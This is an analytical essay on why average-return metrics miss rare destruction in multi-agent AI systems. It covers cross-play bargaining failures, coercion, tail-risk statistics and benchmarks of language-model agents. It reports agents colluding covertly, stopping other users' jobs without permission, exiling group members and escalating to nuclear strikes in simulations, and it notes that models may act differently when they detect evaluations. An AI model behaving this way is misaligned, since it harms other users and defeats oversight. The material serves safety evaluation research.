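*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) describes the field's standard practice of training and evaluating agents together, and notes that agents trained this way can form conventions that break down with new partners. Self-play, which tests agents with partners from the same training run, is therefore a poor guide to bargaining. Two agents that have played Chicken together for thousands of episodes may have settled which of them yields, but agents from different companies have no such convention.

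Stastny and colleagues measured how much this matters by training pairs of agents in four environments. Two of the environments have one obvious way to cooperate, and the other two have competing outcomes that can each be defended as fair.

| Environment | What the agents do | Rival fair outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or defect in every round | No |
| Coin Game | Collect coins of either colour, with a loss to the other player for theft | No |
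| Iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Choose a concert in every round, with payoffs of 4, 1 or 2, 2 if they match | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Step together onto a shared coin that favours one of them, or take a coin of their own colour alone | Yes |

The experiments used two learning methods known for producing cooperation. With Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what the other learns next. With approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), an agent learns a cooperative policy and a punishing one, and switches to punishment when it detects a defection. The cooperative policy maximises a welfare function, a formula for ranking outcomes for the pair. Some agents used the sum of the two payoffs, and others used that sum minus a penalty for inequality.

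To compare such different games, Stastny and colleagues calculated a normalised score. For a welfare function w, it is

(w(actual outcome) − w(breakdown)) / (w(best outcome) − w(breakdown)).

They calculated this score for every welfare function in use and kept the highest value. A pair therefore scores 1 if it does perfectly by at least one welfare function, and 0 if cooperation fails completely. In the concert game, a pair that always meets at Bach gets the maximum total of 5 and scores 1. A pair that always meets at Stravinsky can also score 1, by the welfare function that penalises inequality. A pair that never meets scores 0.

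In self-play, the agents generally cooperated. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs, a test called cross-play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, the agents still typically cooperated. In the two games with competing fair outcomes, scores fell somewhat when both agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. Coordination can also fail with LOLA, even though its designers don't have to choose a welfare function. In the concert game, separate LOLA runs settled on different concerts, so agents from those runs failed to meet when paired.

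The cross-play scores for amTFT in the bargaining Coin Game show how uneven the failure was. A "flexible" agent accepts either standard.

| First agent | Second agent: total payoff | Second agent: total with inequality penalty | Second agent: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Total with inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

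The same two standards scored 0.12 or 0.92 depending on which agent held which, probably because the shared coin favours one agent. If the disadvantaged agent cares about equality, it sometimes takes a coin of its own as compensation, and a partner that cares only about the total sees this as breaking the agreement. The dispute doesn't arise when the disadvantaged agent cares only about the total, because it never asks for compensation. The average across the four pairings of inflexible agents is 0.70, which looks like moderate success even though one pairing broke down almost completely.

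The agents in that breakdown were punishing each other for following a different standard of fairness. Stastny and colleagues found that amTFT classified some moves as defection even though the other agent was trying to maximise an impartial welfare function. They had also made the punishment harsher than in the original method, so that the punishing agent minimised its opponent's reward instead of acting selfishly. The worst an agent could do in this game was stop coins from being collected, which leaves both with 0. The same misclassification could do real damage if the agents had weapons.

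A flexible agent changes its standard when it sees its partner following another one, and punishes only behavior that fits none of the standards it accepts. Replacing either agent in the worst pairing with a flexible one raised the score from 0.12 to at least 0.69. But a flexible agent ends up accepting an inflexible one's terms. Each company therefore has some reason to send an inflexible agent and hope the other side's will adapt, which makes the choice of agent another game of Chicken.

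The experiment used only small two-player games, and its methods assume that each agent knows the other's rewards. The researchers picked the training settings that worked best in self-play, which may have made the drop in cross-play look larger. They also discarded some runs, including LOLA runs in which neither agent learned to pick up coins, so the scores do not measure how often training fails. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all LOLA agents reached similar, fairly equal outcomes, so the evidence of a clash there comes mainly from amTFT. Even so, a few clear cases are enough to support the central finding that agents with excellent returns among their own training partners can fail almost completely with an equally cooperative agent they did not train with.

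### Threats that work

If the target of a threat always gives in, the threatener never has to carry it out and the group's return stays high.

*Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests whether standard measures can detect coercion. In its simple foraging game, one agent, the "Tyrant", can penalise the others, but they cannot penalise it. The group settled into behaviour that earned high rewards, and standard measures could barely distinguish it from a group whose members all had the same powers. A "coercion index", which tracks how the other agents yield to credible threats, did reveal the difference. The study draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between agreement that people reach through reasons and compliance that someone obtains strategically, both of which are compatible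 with high reward.

Suppose four agents gather 100 apples, 25 each. One of them then acquires the power to punish, and the other three hand over 5 apples each to avoid it. The returns are now 40, 20, 20 and 20. The average is still 25, and peace is still at its maximum because the agent hasn't used its power. Equality falls from 1 to 0.85, but it would fall by the same amount if the agent had gained the same lead by being better at finding apples. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter can remove the power to punish and run the game again. The lead will disappear only if it depended on the threat of punishment.

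Measuring equality does reveal some abuses. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), equality fell from 0.94 to as low as 0.67 in a game of Cleanup when two of the four agents could use secret tools to collude against the others. But a threatener that wants something other than apples might not cause such a drop.

A threat that always succeeds destroys nothing, so an average return that ignores it is accurate for the test, but it may be badly wrong as a forecast. Suppose again that carrying out a threat takes 5 points from the threatener and 50 from the target. If targets refuse once in 10,000 threats, the average loss is 0.0055 points per threat, which no one would notice. If the threatener then behaves the same way with agents from another developer that have committed never to give in, the pair loses 55 points every time it carries out a threat.

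### People outside the game

As with Critch's production web, an average over the agents' returns leaves out everyone else unless the experimenter records what happens to them. The equality score in Cleanup reflected the harm to the victims of collusion only because they were players with returns of their own. If the same two agents had enriched themselves by harming people downstream of the river, the equality score could have stayed perfect.

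Making the agents care about one another does not solve this problem. Wei and colleagues train agents to value both the group's rewards and an equal division of them, and the environments in Pant and Yu's collection offer a fully cooperative reward setting. In both cases, the group includes only the agents in the game. Pant and Yu calibrated four of their environments to real business relationships, including the alliance between Renault and Nissan and the joint production of LCD screens by Samsung and Sony. Partners in such ventures could raise their joint return by inventing a better product or by agreeing to overcharge their customers. If the score leaves out the effect on customers, both strategies look equally cooperative.

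The distortion has no upper limit. Suppose five agents run an orchard and earn 100 points each by using a pesticide that makes the neighbouring village lose 5,000 points. Without the pesticide, they would earn 80 each. The average return is 20 points per agent higher with the pesticide, although the village's loss is fifty times the agents' combined gain of 100 points. More test episodes, new partners or a deadlier beam would not change that result.

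### When the average is enough

Defenders of the average return usually argue that fighting hurts the fighters, so agents that often fight will score badly. There is good evidence for this. Altmann and colleagues estimated the payoffs in a two-agent orchard where each agent could stun the other. When both held back, each earned about 0.3 points per step. When both stunned each other and stripped the trees, each earned about 0.06, a fall of 80% that would be hard to miss in the average return.

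Widespread free-riding is just as easy to see. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that, without punishment, the average contribution to a public good fell from 81% of the endowment to 31% over 50 steps of a language model's training. In the four-player game with 40 tokens, the same fall would reduce the group's total from about 59 tokens to 47. Policy B would also be easy to reject if its fights were common. If one in every 20 episodes had a fight, the policy's mean return would be −405, and a test of 100 episodes would have less than a 1% chance of including no fights.

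But the two-agent orchard also shows that even frequent aggression can raise the average return. When only one agent attacked, it earned about 0.9 points per step and its victim about −0.01, for an average of about 0.445. When neither attacked, each earned 0.3. A researcher who selected agents by their average return would therefore prefer an attacker and a victim to two agents that share. (Because the attacker and victim together earn more than two cooperators, these payoffs fail the third of Leibo and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma.) Selecting by average return therefore guards only against conflict that makes the group as a whole poorer.

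With that restriction, an average return is good evidence that a failure is absent if the failure would occur many times in the test, would substantially reduce the agents' return, and would affect only those whose outcomes the score includes. The test partners must also resemble those the agents will meet later. An experiment on the six farming companies could meet all these conditions, because overpumping happens every season, all six companies lose income when the wells run dry, and the same six systems keep dealing with one another. The researcher would still have to include in the score any households that drink from the aquifer.

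An experiment on the port and the electricity supplier would probably meet none of these conditions. Their systems come from different developers and may clash only once, the harm could spread to a hospital on the same power lines, and each threat may have won concessions until the day of the clash. The average return from years of successful negotiations would provide almost no information about the clash itself.

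## Choosing measures that register rare destruction

Measures can register destruction only if the game allows it. When it does, the choice of measures often determines whether readers of the results find out about the damage. The two bargaining policies from the discussion of average returns show why this choice matters. Policy A earns 60 points in every episode. Policy B earns 100, except in one episode in 1,000, which ends in a fight and earns −10,000.

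### Report how often and how badly

For each kind of failure, a researcher should report how many episodes it occurred in, how many episodes the test contained, and how bad each case was. An expected loss combines these figures into one number. Losing 10 points in every episode and losing 10,000 points once in 1,000 episodes both average 10 points per episode. The steady loss would take 500 episodes to bankrupt a firm with 5,000 points, but the rare loss would bankrupt it in one.

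Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI systems, incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses appear to be rising. A prominent case in 2022 involved an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, while cases in 2026 include a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits.

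Damage and shortfall need separate rows for a similar reason. Suppose the best possible result is 100 points and the baseline, the result of not negotiating, is 0.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with damage | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Damage in such an episode | – | 10,000 |
| Average damage per episode | 0 | 10 |
| Average shortfall per episode | 40 | 10.1 |

B does about four times better than A on shortfall, because A falls 40 points short every time. Only the rows on damage show that A never leaves anyone worse off than before, and that B occasionally does so on a huge scale.

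The severity scale is the weak point, because any cutoff for a catastrophe is as arbitrary as the figure of −10,000. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), which trains agents to defend computer networks, calls an episode catastrophic when its mean alert level exceeds 8. One of its methods did better than a simpler method in the worst 10% of episodes but had catastrophic episodes more often, so the two measures ranked the methods differently.

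A researcher can limit this problem by fixing the cutoff before running the test, reporting results for several cutoffs, and describing the loss (for example, a week without power or a dead lake). Irreversible losses belong in a separate list, however rare they are. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, holds that such a harm is never acceptable just because its expected value is small.

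### Add a tail measure

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean result in the worst share of episodes. To find it at 1% for policy B, take 1,000 typical episodes and keep the worst ten. One of these is the fight and the other nine earned 100 each, so the CVaR is

(−10,000 + 9 × 100) / 10 = −910.

Policy A earned 60 in every episode, including its worst ten. Policy B has the higher average, 89.9 to 60, but A scores higher on the tail measure, 60 to −910.

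The result depends on the share.

| Worst share of episodes | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary average) | 60 | 89.9 |
| 25% | 60 | 59.6 |
| 10% | 60 | −1 |
| 1% | 60 | −910 |
| 0.1% | 60 | −10,000 |

Writers on finance usually apply CVaR to losses instead of returns, so a higher figure is worse and "99%" refers to the worst 1% of outcomes. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) follows that convention. A report should therefore state whether a higher CVaR is better or worse.

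Tail measures can distinguish agents that look identical on average. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in a survival game and counted violations such as killing harmless creatures. Four training methods were indistinguishable on a plot of average return against average violations. The researchers then compared agents with similar returns and a limit of one violation per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, agents trained to respect the limit in every episode averaged 1.04 violations, compared with 1.14 for agents trained to respect it on average and 2.20 for agents trained on a weighted sum of reward and violations.

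Some statistics that seem just as cautious would not register B's fights. The cutoff for the worst 1% of episodes, called the value at risk, is 100 for B, because 999 episodes in 1,000 earn that much. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, is also 100. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the interquartile mean as a way to compare algorithms after only a few training runs, and recommends adding worst-case and tail measures when safety is at stake. Flageat, Lim and Cully, in *Beyond Expected Return* (2024), subtract a multiple of the spread from the average return. They chose to measure the spread by the median distance from the median because outliers hardly affect it. For B this distance is zero, so the adjusted score is the same as the average return, 89.9.

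CVaR has the opposite weakness, because it can depend on very few episodes. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the 1% CVaR for B is the average of the worst ten. The test has a 37% chance of containing no fight, in which case the estimate is 100 and B looks better than A. It has another 37% chance of containing exactly one fight, which gives the correct value of −910, and an 18% chance of containing two, which gives −1,920. Researchers who report a CVaR should therefore say how many episodes it is based on and how far off it could be.

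Training on a tail measure suffers from the same shortage of examples. In the network-defence study, agents trained to improve their CVaR had catastrophic outcomes in 9% of episodes, compared with 1.5% for agents trained with an ordinary method. According to the study, this happened because the training was too short to provide enough varied episodes.

### State what a clean record proves

Suppose a test of n independent episodes contains no fight. If fights occurred at a rate p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n and lower when p is higher, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n.

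*R-BED* shows that it takes exactly 29 clean runs to bring the bound below one in 10, 299 for one in 100, and 2,995 for one in 1,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a bound of one in a billion would take about three billion. A single failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so certifying one in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 runs.

An upper bound is the highest plausible rate of fights, not an estimate of the actual rate, and even a low bound may not be reassuring. After 3,000 tests without a fight, a company that then conducted a million negotiations could still face 1,000 fights.

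A clean record is good evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers how to tell whether a system fails at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean trials should reduce the odds on the higher rate to about a fourteenth of their earlier value. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record should reduce those odds only to about three quarters of their earlier value.

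All these figures assume independent runs, which many experiments lack. Suppose a researcher trains three pairs of agents and tests each pair for 1,000 episodes without a fight. The tests are good evidence about those three pairs, but they give the researcher only three data points on how often training produces a dangerous pair, so the upper bound on that rate is 63%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems, reports no false alarms in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Dividing the same data into 54 finer units lowers the bound to 5.4%. The protocol bases its safety verdict on the components and treats the finer count as descriptive only.

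Published failure rates of zero are often hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how developers report tests that found few or no failures. One count was of repeated attempts at a single task, another was of tasks with 30 attempts each, and a third was of challenges with 5 to 30 attempts each. None of these counts can be used directly as a number of independent trials. Some developers reported 0% without saying what it was a percentage of or whether they had rounded it.

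*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing trained agents, saves effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. A researcher who decides when to stop by checking the results repeatedly needs a statistical bound designed for repeated checks, because otherwise they could stop when the results happen to look good. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses such a bound and finds that it increases the number of runs by only a small factor.

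Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Three thousand episodes of self-play without destruction are very weak evidence of how a system will behave with partners from another company. Kaur also points out that models can behave differently when they detect an evaluation, and running more episodes of the same kind would not correct for that.

### Look for failures too rare to sample

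When a test of realistic size would probably contain no failures, a researcher can search for them, make them more frequent and adjust the estimate to account for that, or extrapolate from near misses.

An adversarial search looks for the partners, offers or messages that make an agent start a fight. One success proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it would occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a search can find failures too unusual to matter in practice and miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. For testing under a limited budget, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a few quick tests to choose which prompts to test many more times.

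A failed search is evidence of safety only if the search is more likely to succeed against a dangerous agent than a safe one. In an example from Kaur, a search succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed search then divides the odds that a system is dangerous by nine, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary trials provide when the failure rate is one in 1,000. If the search succeeds against 90% of both, a failed search is not evidence either way. A researcher could estimate these rates by trying the search on agents deliberately trained to fight and on agents that cannot fight.

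Importance sampling estimates how often an agent fails. The researcher alters the agent so that it fails more often, then weights each failure by how likely the original agent was to behave the same way, relative to the altered one. Suppose an altered agent starts a fight in 100 of 1,000 episodes, and each of those episodes was 10,000 times less likely with the original. The original's rate is then 0.1/10,000, or one in 100,000. Measuring that rate to within about 10% by plain testing would take on the order of ten million runs, according to *SCARCE* (2026), which describes a method for estimating rare failures.

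Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, changed language models' internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. This let them estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain testing would. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated rates as low as one in a billion by altering the weights of two small models. They mostly studied simple events, such as whether a certain word fragment appears in the output, because they could check the true rates independently. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of their estimates with the smaller model typically came within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

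Both methods require access to the model's weights. They also require an altered model that fails in all the important ways the original does. If the original sometimes starts fights because it misreads an offer, and the altered model starts them only out of aggression, the estimate will probably be too low. Yang and colleagues warn that this error may not be detectable from the sample.

Each estimate also applies to only one starting point. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request raised one model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. They tested only single answers, but in a negotiation the researcher would also have to model the partner's reply at every turn.

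*SCARCE* builds on another approach, which splits a rare event into stages. If one negotiation in 50 produces a threat, the target refuses one threat in 40, and the threatener carries out one refused threat in 50, then one negotiation in 100,000 ends with a threat being carried out. Each stage is common enough to measure, especially if the researcher can restart the agents from the moment of a threat or a refusal. The hard part is choosing stages that every route to the failure passes through.

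Extrapolation uses near misses to estimate the risk of rare destruction. Pérez Mendoza and Godin build on a method that fits a curve to all losses above some threshold and extends it to losses larger than any in the data. A low threshold supplies more data, but the curve may not fit the extremes, while a high threshold leaves very few observations. Jones and colleagues instead scored each request for how likely it was to produce a harmful answer, then extended a straight line through the ten highest scores. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

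That experiment drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The method can fail when the highest scores do not follow the line, or when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks.

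Extrapolating from returns alone would fail for Policy B. Every episode before its first fight earns exactly 100, so the returns show no near misses to extrapolate from and the forecast is 100. The researcher would need a graded measure of danger, such as how far apart the two sides' demands were when they settled.

### Record the steps towards breakdown

A record of demands, threats, refusals and punishments can give warning while the average return is still high. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, October 2026) suggests how informative such a record can be. Two copies of a language model bargained over road space, one for self-driving vehicles and the other for human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, both claimed a share of the road, and they reached agreement if the claims totalled no more than the whole road.

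The researchers counted an escalation whenever one agent pressed the other to change its position, or dismissed that position, and the other responded by raising its claim. Of the 1,080 negotiations, 330 broke down, and all of these contained an escalation. So did 20 of the 750 that ended in agreement, which means that 94% of the negotiations with an escalation broke down.

The agents' claims differed more between successful and failed negotiations than their language did. After one agent pressed the other, the reply contained more pressure in 43% of cases when the negotiation eventually succeeded and 42% when it failed. But the second agent raised its claim in 42% of these cases when the negotiation succeeded and 67% when it failed. Recording only hostile language would have missed most of this difference.

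Escalation is a warning sign, but the study does not establish that it causes breakdown. Zhou and colleagues note that failed negotiations usually run for all five rounds, which gives agents more chances to escalate. An agent cannot raise its claim until the second round, so a negotiation that ends in the first round offers no chances, one that ends in the second offers two, and one that runs all five offers eight. The agents' instructions may also have caused both the escalation and the breakdown. When both agents had aggressive goals, only about 30% of negotiations succeeded, compared with nearly all when both had fair goals. Raising a claim also moves the total further from agreement by definition.

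A researcher could test for causation by preventing the second agent from raising its claim after pressure and checking whether fewer negotiations break down. Comparing negotiations still open in the same round would at least control for differences in length.

Escalation would also be a less reliable sign of breakdown where breakdowns are rare. Suppose only one negotiation in 1,000 breaks down, and escalation still occurs in every negotiation that breaks down and in 2.7% of the rest. Fewer than 4% of escalations would then lead to breakdown. Recording escalations would still be useful, because a test of 1,000 negotiations would give the researcher about 27 to study even if no negotiation broke down.

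A breakdown in this experiment was mild because the agents still received shares in proportion to their traffic, though the delay reduced the value of those shares by about a third. The study is therefore evidence about failure to agree, but not about destruction. Some dangerous failures might not produce such a trail. For example, two agents that secretly bind themselves to incompatible demands before they meet could start fighting without any earlier exchange.

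### Keep the average

A tail measure used alone would reward excessive caution. An agent that refuses every negotiation gets 0 in every episode, which beats B's −910 at 1%, and only the average shows how much it gives up. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a less extreme example in which an agent repeatedly decides whether to keep or replace something. The policy with the best CVaR lowered the average cost of the worst cases from 15.47 to 15.22, but raised the overall average from 6.01 to 8.13. Few people would accept an average cost about a third higher to improve the worst cases by less than 2%, unless those cases were ruinous.

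Free-riding shows how it can be useful to measure both average payoffs and the worst episodes. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents guard against the possibility that their partners will stop contributing, which makes them free-ride less. In an example with two robots moving an object, moderate caution raises each robot's average payoff, but too much lowers it because the robots spend more effort than the result is worth. Someone who looked only at the worst episodes could easily miss this drop in the average.

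Singh and colleagues object to averaging harm because good conduct in one episode does not restore a creature killed in another. That objection doesn't apply to losses that later gains can make up for, and for those the average return is still the most useful single number.

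## Reading the experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents are more like the systems that companies deploy than the learners in a simulated orchard are. They take instructions in ordinary language, and nobody has trained them as partners for the game they are playing. Researchers rarely score them by average return, but the measures they usually report are also incomplete: how often a resource survives, how often the agents make the best joint choice, or how many games each model wins.

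### Lakes, laws and exile

The lake with 100 fish, five users and twelve rounds works much like GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. The main addition is that the agents talk after each catch. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses the same lake without the talking and treats it as collapsed once fewer than 5 fish remain. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and the best reached a survival rate of only 54%.

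Those models are long out of date, and the result never clearly showed free-riding. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the collapses to agents that could not reason about the long-term effects of their catches. Such an agent might well overfish a lake even if no other agent fished there. GovSim can also show agents ruining a commons but not fighting, because overfishing is the only way they can hurt one another.

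A high survival rate can also hide waste. Five agents that take one fish each per round keep the fish stock from collapsing in every run, but they catch 60 fish when they could have caught 650. *Theory of Scene* reports the total catch alongside survival, which would reveal such waste. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines GovSim's five measures into one score that gives most weight to survival and to avoiding overuse, so agents that catch too little could still score well. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports excessive caution in groups that missed about 44% of their deadlines in some conditions and 19% in others.

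*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) makes it risky for agents to take too few fish. Each of five agents needs 7 fish a round and drops out for good if it cannot cover a shortage from its savings. The agents can also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and those that pass take effect. Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each in every condition.

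The lake could supply 50 fish a round, and the agents needed only 35. Yet without laws, they got through all twelve rounds with nobody starving in only 21 of 40 runs, and with laws, they did so in 30. Once Rehm allowed for the number of comparisons, even a difference this large could easily have been due to chance.

In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not for five. The success rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Letting the models reason at length before they proposed laws and voted raised the success rate with laws to 27.5%, as did starting the group with a treasury of 100 units.

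In all eleven successful runs with longer reasoning, the group removed members, whereas in ten of the eleven successful runs with a treasury, it kept all five. The headline score counts only starvation as a failure, so a group that exiles someone can still count as a success.

Agents were also more willing to approve an exile when they couldn't see who would be exiled. In a controlled replay of one law, voters approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later. Anyone checking such a group for harm would have to count the removals so far and also read the laws for delayed effects.

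### When every user has a separate agent

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people who share a resource, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or a software release queue. They used 77 scenarios and five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. In each scenario, they compared a team of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served everyone.

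In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers wanted more work done overnight than their shared budget allowed. The score was the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible total.

| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could message each other | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

The gap is large, but much of it doesn't look like free-riding. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. These idle agents weren't free-riding, because an agent that never submits its user's jobs gets nothing for that user. The smaller teams outperformed the coordinator once they had a leader instructed to put the most valuable jobs first. So the teams had lacked someone to set priorities, a problem that a group with a single shared goal could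 also have.

The other settings support the same conclusion. In the group orders, one user had a special request, which the coordinator honoured about twice as often as the teams did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams successfully booked urgent patients 70.5% of the time. New instructions, such as to finish the booking before ending the call, raised this to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. Such instructions would probably not have resolved a real conflict of interest so easily.

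The computing scenarios came closer to conflict. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about 4 to 7 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another language model judged whether the owner had agreed, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's. Episodes with these takeovers usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. A group can look more successful because some members are pushing others aside, as with the beam in the orchard.

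No outcome in these settings could be worth less than zero, since a stopped job is worth nothing. The experiments are good evidence that separate agents waste shared resources, but only weak evidence about how far they would go in a dispute. Paliskara and colleagues point to other research, published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which agents with incompatible goals escalated into a "turf war".

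### A benchmark that covers both failures

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios about serious risks, each built on one of six small games. The model reads the story from one player's side and recommends an action, then does the same for the other player. The score, called utilitarian accuracy, is the share of scenarios in which the two actions produce the highest total payoff.

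| Game | Scenarios | Average accuracy | A typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 0.47 | At least one side defects |
| Chicken | 379 | 0.77 | A crash, or one side yields alone |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 0.57 | At least one side plays safe |
| Coordination | 180 | 0.80 | The sides choose different options |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 141 | 0.47 | The sides choose different options |
| No Conflict | 28 | 1.00 | Almost none |

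Overall accuracy was 0.61, but results differed widely between models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best joint outcome in 98% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

A crash in Chicken lowers the score as much as a missed meeting in Bach or Stravinsky. Readers have to work out how often the models crashed from two other results. Both sides swerved in 77% of Chicken scenarios and exactly one swerved in 13%, which leaves 10% for crashes and unusable answers together. This remainder is about 2% for Opus 4.5 and about 21% for Grok 4.1 Fast. These remainders are a much better measure of the danger of a fight than the accuracy of 0.77.

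The payoffs don't reflect how much the stakes differ between scenarios, because they all lie on the same 21-point scale, from −10 to 10. One scenario concerns two companies whose AI models could help criminals make biological weapons. In another, two psychiatrists consider rushing patients through consent forms for a drug trial. A researcher who added up the payoffs would see little difference between a scandal and a massacre. The narrow scale affects the scoring but not the stakes described to the models, because the stories they read in the main test contain no numbers.

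The most worrying result came from an intervention meant to help. Cobben and colleagues told six of the models that the other party had signed a binding contract to take the cooperative action. Average accuracy over all the games rose by 3 points, but the crash rate in Chicken rose from 6% to 38%. Each side was told that the other was bound to swerve, and the best reply to that is to drive straight on. A simple message promising to swerve raised the crash rate to 26%. A real contract would have bound the side that signed it, so the contract result is partly a product of the design, but it still shows that average accuracy can improve while crashes become much more common.

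Cobben and colleagues also estimated how models would do with partners from other developers, by combining answers they had already collected. Accuracy was 6 points lower on average than with two copies of one model, but 6 points higher in Bach or Stravinsky. In that game, two copies tend to each choose their own preferred option, and pairing different models makes this less likely. In Stastny and colleagues' bargaining games, agents instead did worse with unfamiliar partners, because they had already settled on an outcome with their training partners. Testing with unfamiliar partners, known as cross-play, can therefore reveal a failure or hide one, depending on what the familiar partners have in common.

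The benchmark also bears on whether real cases fit one picture or the other. Its scenarios come from a public list of 1,612 AI risks. GPT-5.1 judged that 604 involved strategic interaction and matched each of these to three games on average. It was told to be generous, so that average somewhat overstates the ambiguity. But some of the ambiguity is real, because the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken differ only in which of the two worst outcomes a player likes least.

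In one scenario, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. If each fears being the only one to hold back more than it fears an arms race, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each thinks the race would end in a war worse than falling behind, it is Chicken. Officials on the same side could disagree about which outcome is worse. Calling a real dispute "a Prisoner's Dilemma" therefore means assuming that each side would rather have an arms race than be the only one to hold back. Someone assessing the risk should work through both versions, especially since the models cooperated much more often in Chicken.

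### Simulated wars

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tests destruction most directly. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Some of the nuclear actions they chose escalated further by accident, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. The experiment can therefore show threats, misread accidents and attacks by a side that expects to lose power, which covers several causes of war that Fearon and Clifton describe.

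In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. That figure may include a game or two without a strike, because two of the options above that level are threats. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concession options, however badly it was losing.

All-out attack was rare by comparison and happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the accident rule turned it into an all-out attack. The models seem to have held back from the worst option, much as players in Chicken become more careful when a crash is worse. But their caution did not reduce the accident rate, which the designer had set at 5% to 15% for nuclear actions.

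The win rates are almost useless for measuring how destructive the games were. Claude won 67% of its games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini 33%. Each game had one winner and one loser, so these rates must average 50% whether the models exchange diplomatic notes or destroy each other's cities. A side wins by gaining territory, which it does by choosing a more aggressive action than its opponent. GPT-5.2's two accidental all-out attacks seem to have counted as victories, since Payne describes Gemini as "annihilated" in both games.

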